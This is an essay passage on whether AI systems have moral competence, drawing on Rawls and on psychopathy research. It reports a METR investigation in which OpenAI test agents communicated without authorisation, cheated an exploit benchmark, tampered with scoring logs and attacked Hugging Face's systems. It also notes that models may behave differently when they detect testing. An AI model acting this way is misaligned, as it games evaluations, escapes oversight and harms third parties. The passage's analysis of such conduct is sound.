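In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

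The test, ExploitGym, measured how well agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI had not authorised the agents to communicate. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026), they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

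The agents kept up a joint plan for days, which few of Cleckley's patients could have done. If METR is right about the purpose, they had nothing against Hugging Face, which was simply in the way. This resembles the robber's treatment of the attendant, but criticizing the agents as indifferent implies that they could have taken the company's interests into account. A lawnmower is indifferent to toads in one sense, yet nobody thinks it has failed to consider them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) warns that even experts slip into language that assumes the understanding or agency in dispute. "Purpose" is safe enough as a summary of what the agents' actions and messages were aimed at.

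### Considerable normative competence

There is some evidence that AI systems can take such interests into account. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that the most advanced language models "already exhibit considerable normative competence". These models can explain the main theories of moral and political philosophy at a graduate level. They can identify what matters morally in an unfamiliar case and apply general principles to it. They can also follow long documents about values, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which go well beyond lists of permitted and forbidden acts.

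Some of the evidence comes from Lazar's paper with Zhu. Philosophers had written a checklist for each of a thousand dilemmas, listing the points a good analysis should cover, and models' free answers had scored poorly against these checklists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, checklists from three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89.0 percent of what the philosophers had listed, whereas the same models' free answers had scored between 68.2 and 71.9.

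The new task may be too easy, though. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 81.2 on it, nearly as much as the best model, while its free answers scored only 54.4. A test that barely separates the weakest model from the strongest is a poor measure of how good the strongest is. Models' checklists also contained more than twice as many points that the other side had missed, and a longer list will naturally include more of someone else's points. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that writing a checklist shows knowledge, and that organising this knowledge into a sound argument is a separate skill. They also report that in tests by Kilov and colleagues, including Lazar, models' moral reasoning was rated at or above human level when the morally important features were clear, but below it when they were not.

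The main argument of *Artificial Persons* is about what an AI system without sentience would need to count as a person in politics. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that a citizen must have a conception of a good life and a sense of justice. A sense of justice involves acting from fair principles, not merely in accordance with them. A man who keeps the rules only while it suits him acts merely in accordance with them. The paper denies that any present system has these capacities, but sees no reason why a future one could not have them.

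To tell the two kinds of conduct apart, they would ask whether the agent would still keep to the principles if it gained by breaking them. This is like asking what the petrol-station robber would do with and without a police car by the pumps. The test is easier to run on a machine, because a researcher can put the same system in thousands of situations, for instance in the majority and then in the minority in a vote. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have done badly on it. This is consistent with the paper's claim, which is only that current models are partly competent, but it suggests that such systems are better at saying what matters than at acting on it, as many psychopaths seem to be.

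Reliable good behaviour would still not be quite enough to show that a system acts on a moral principle. A person might never rob anybody, even when sure the police would not find out, because he was terrified of hell. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest looking inside a model to see whether the principle itself is producing the behaviour. If researchers could do this, a causal explanation would also show which reason the system had acted on. The methods are still new, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Blair had much the same difficulty with patients who wanted to be released from hospital.
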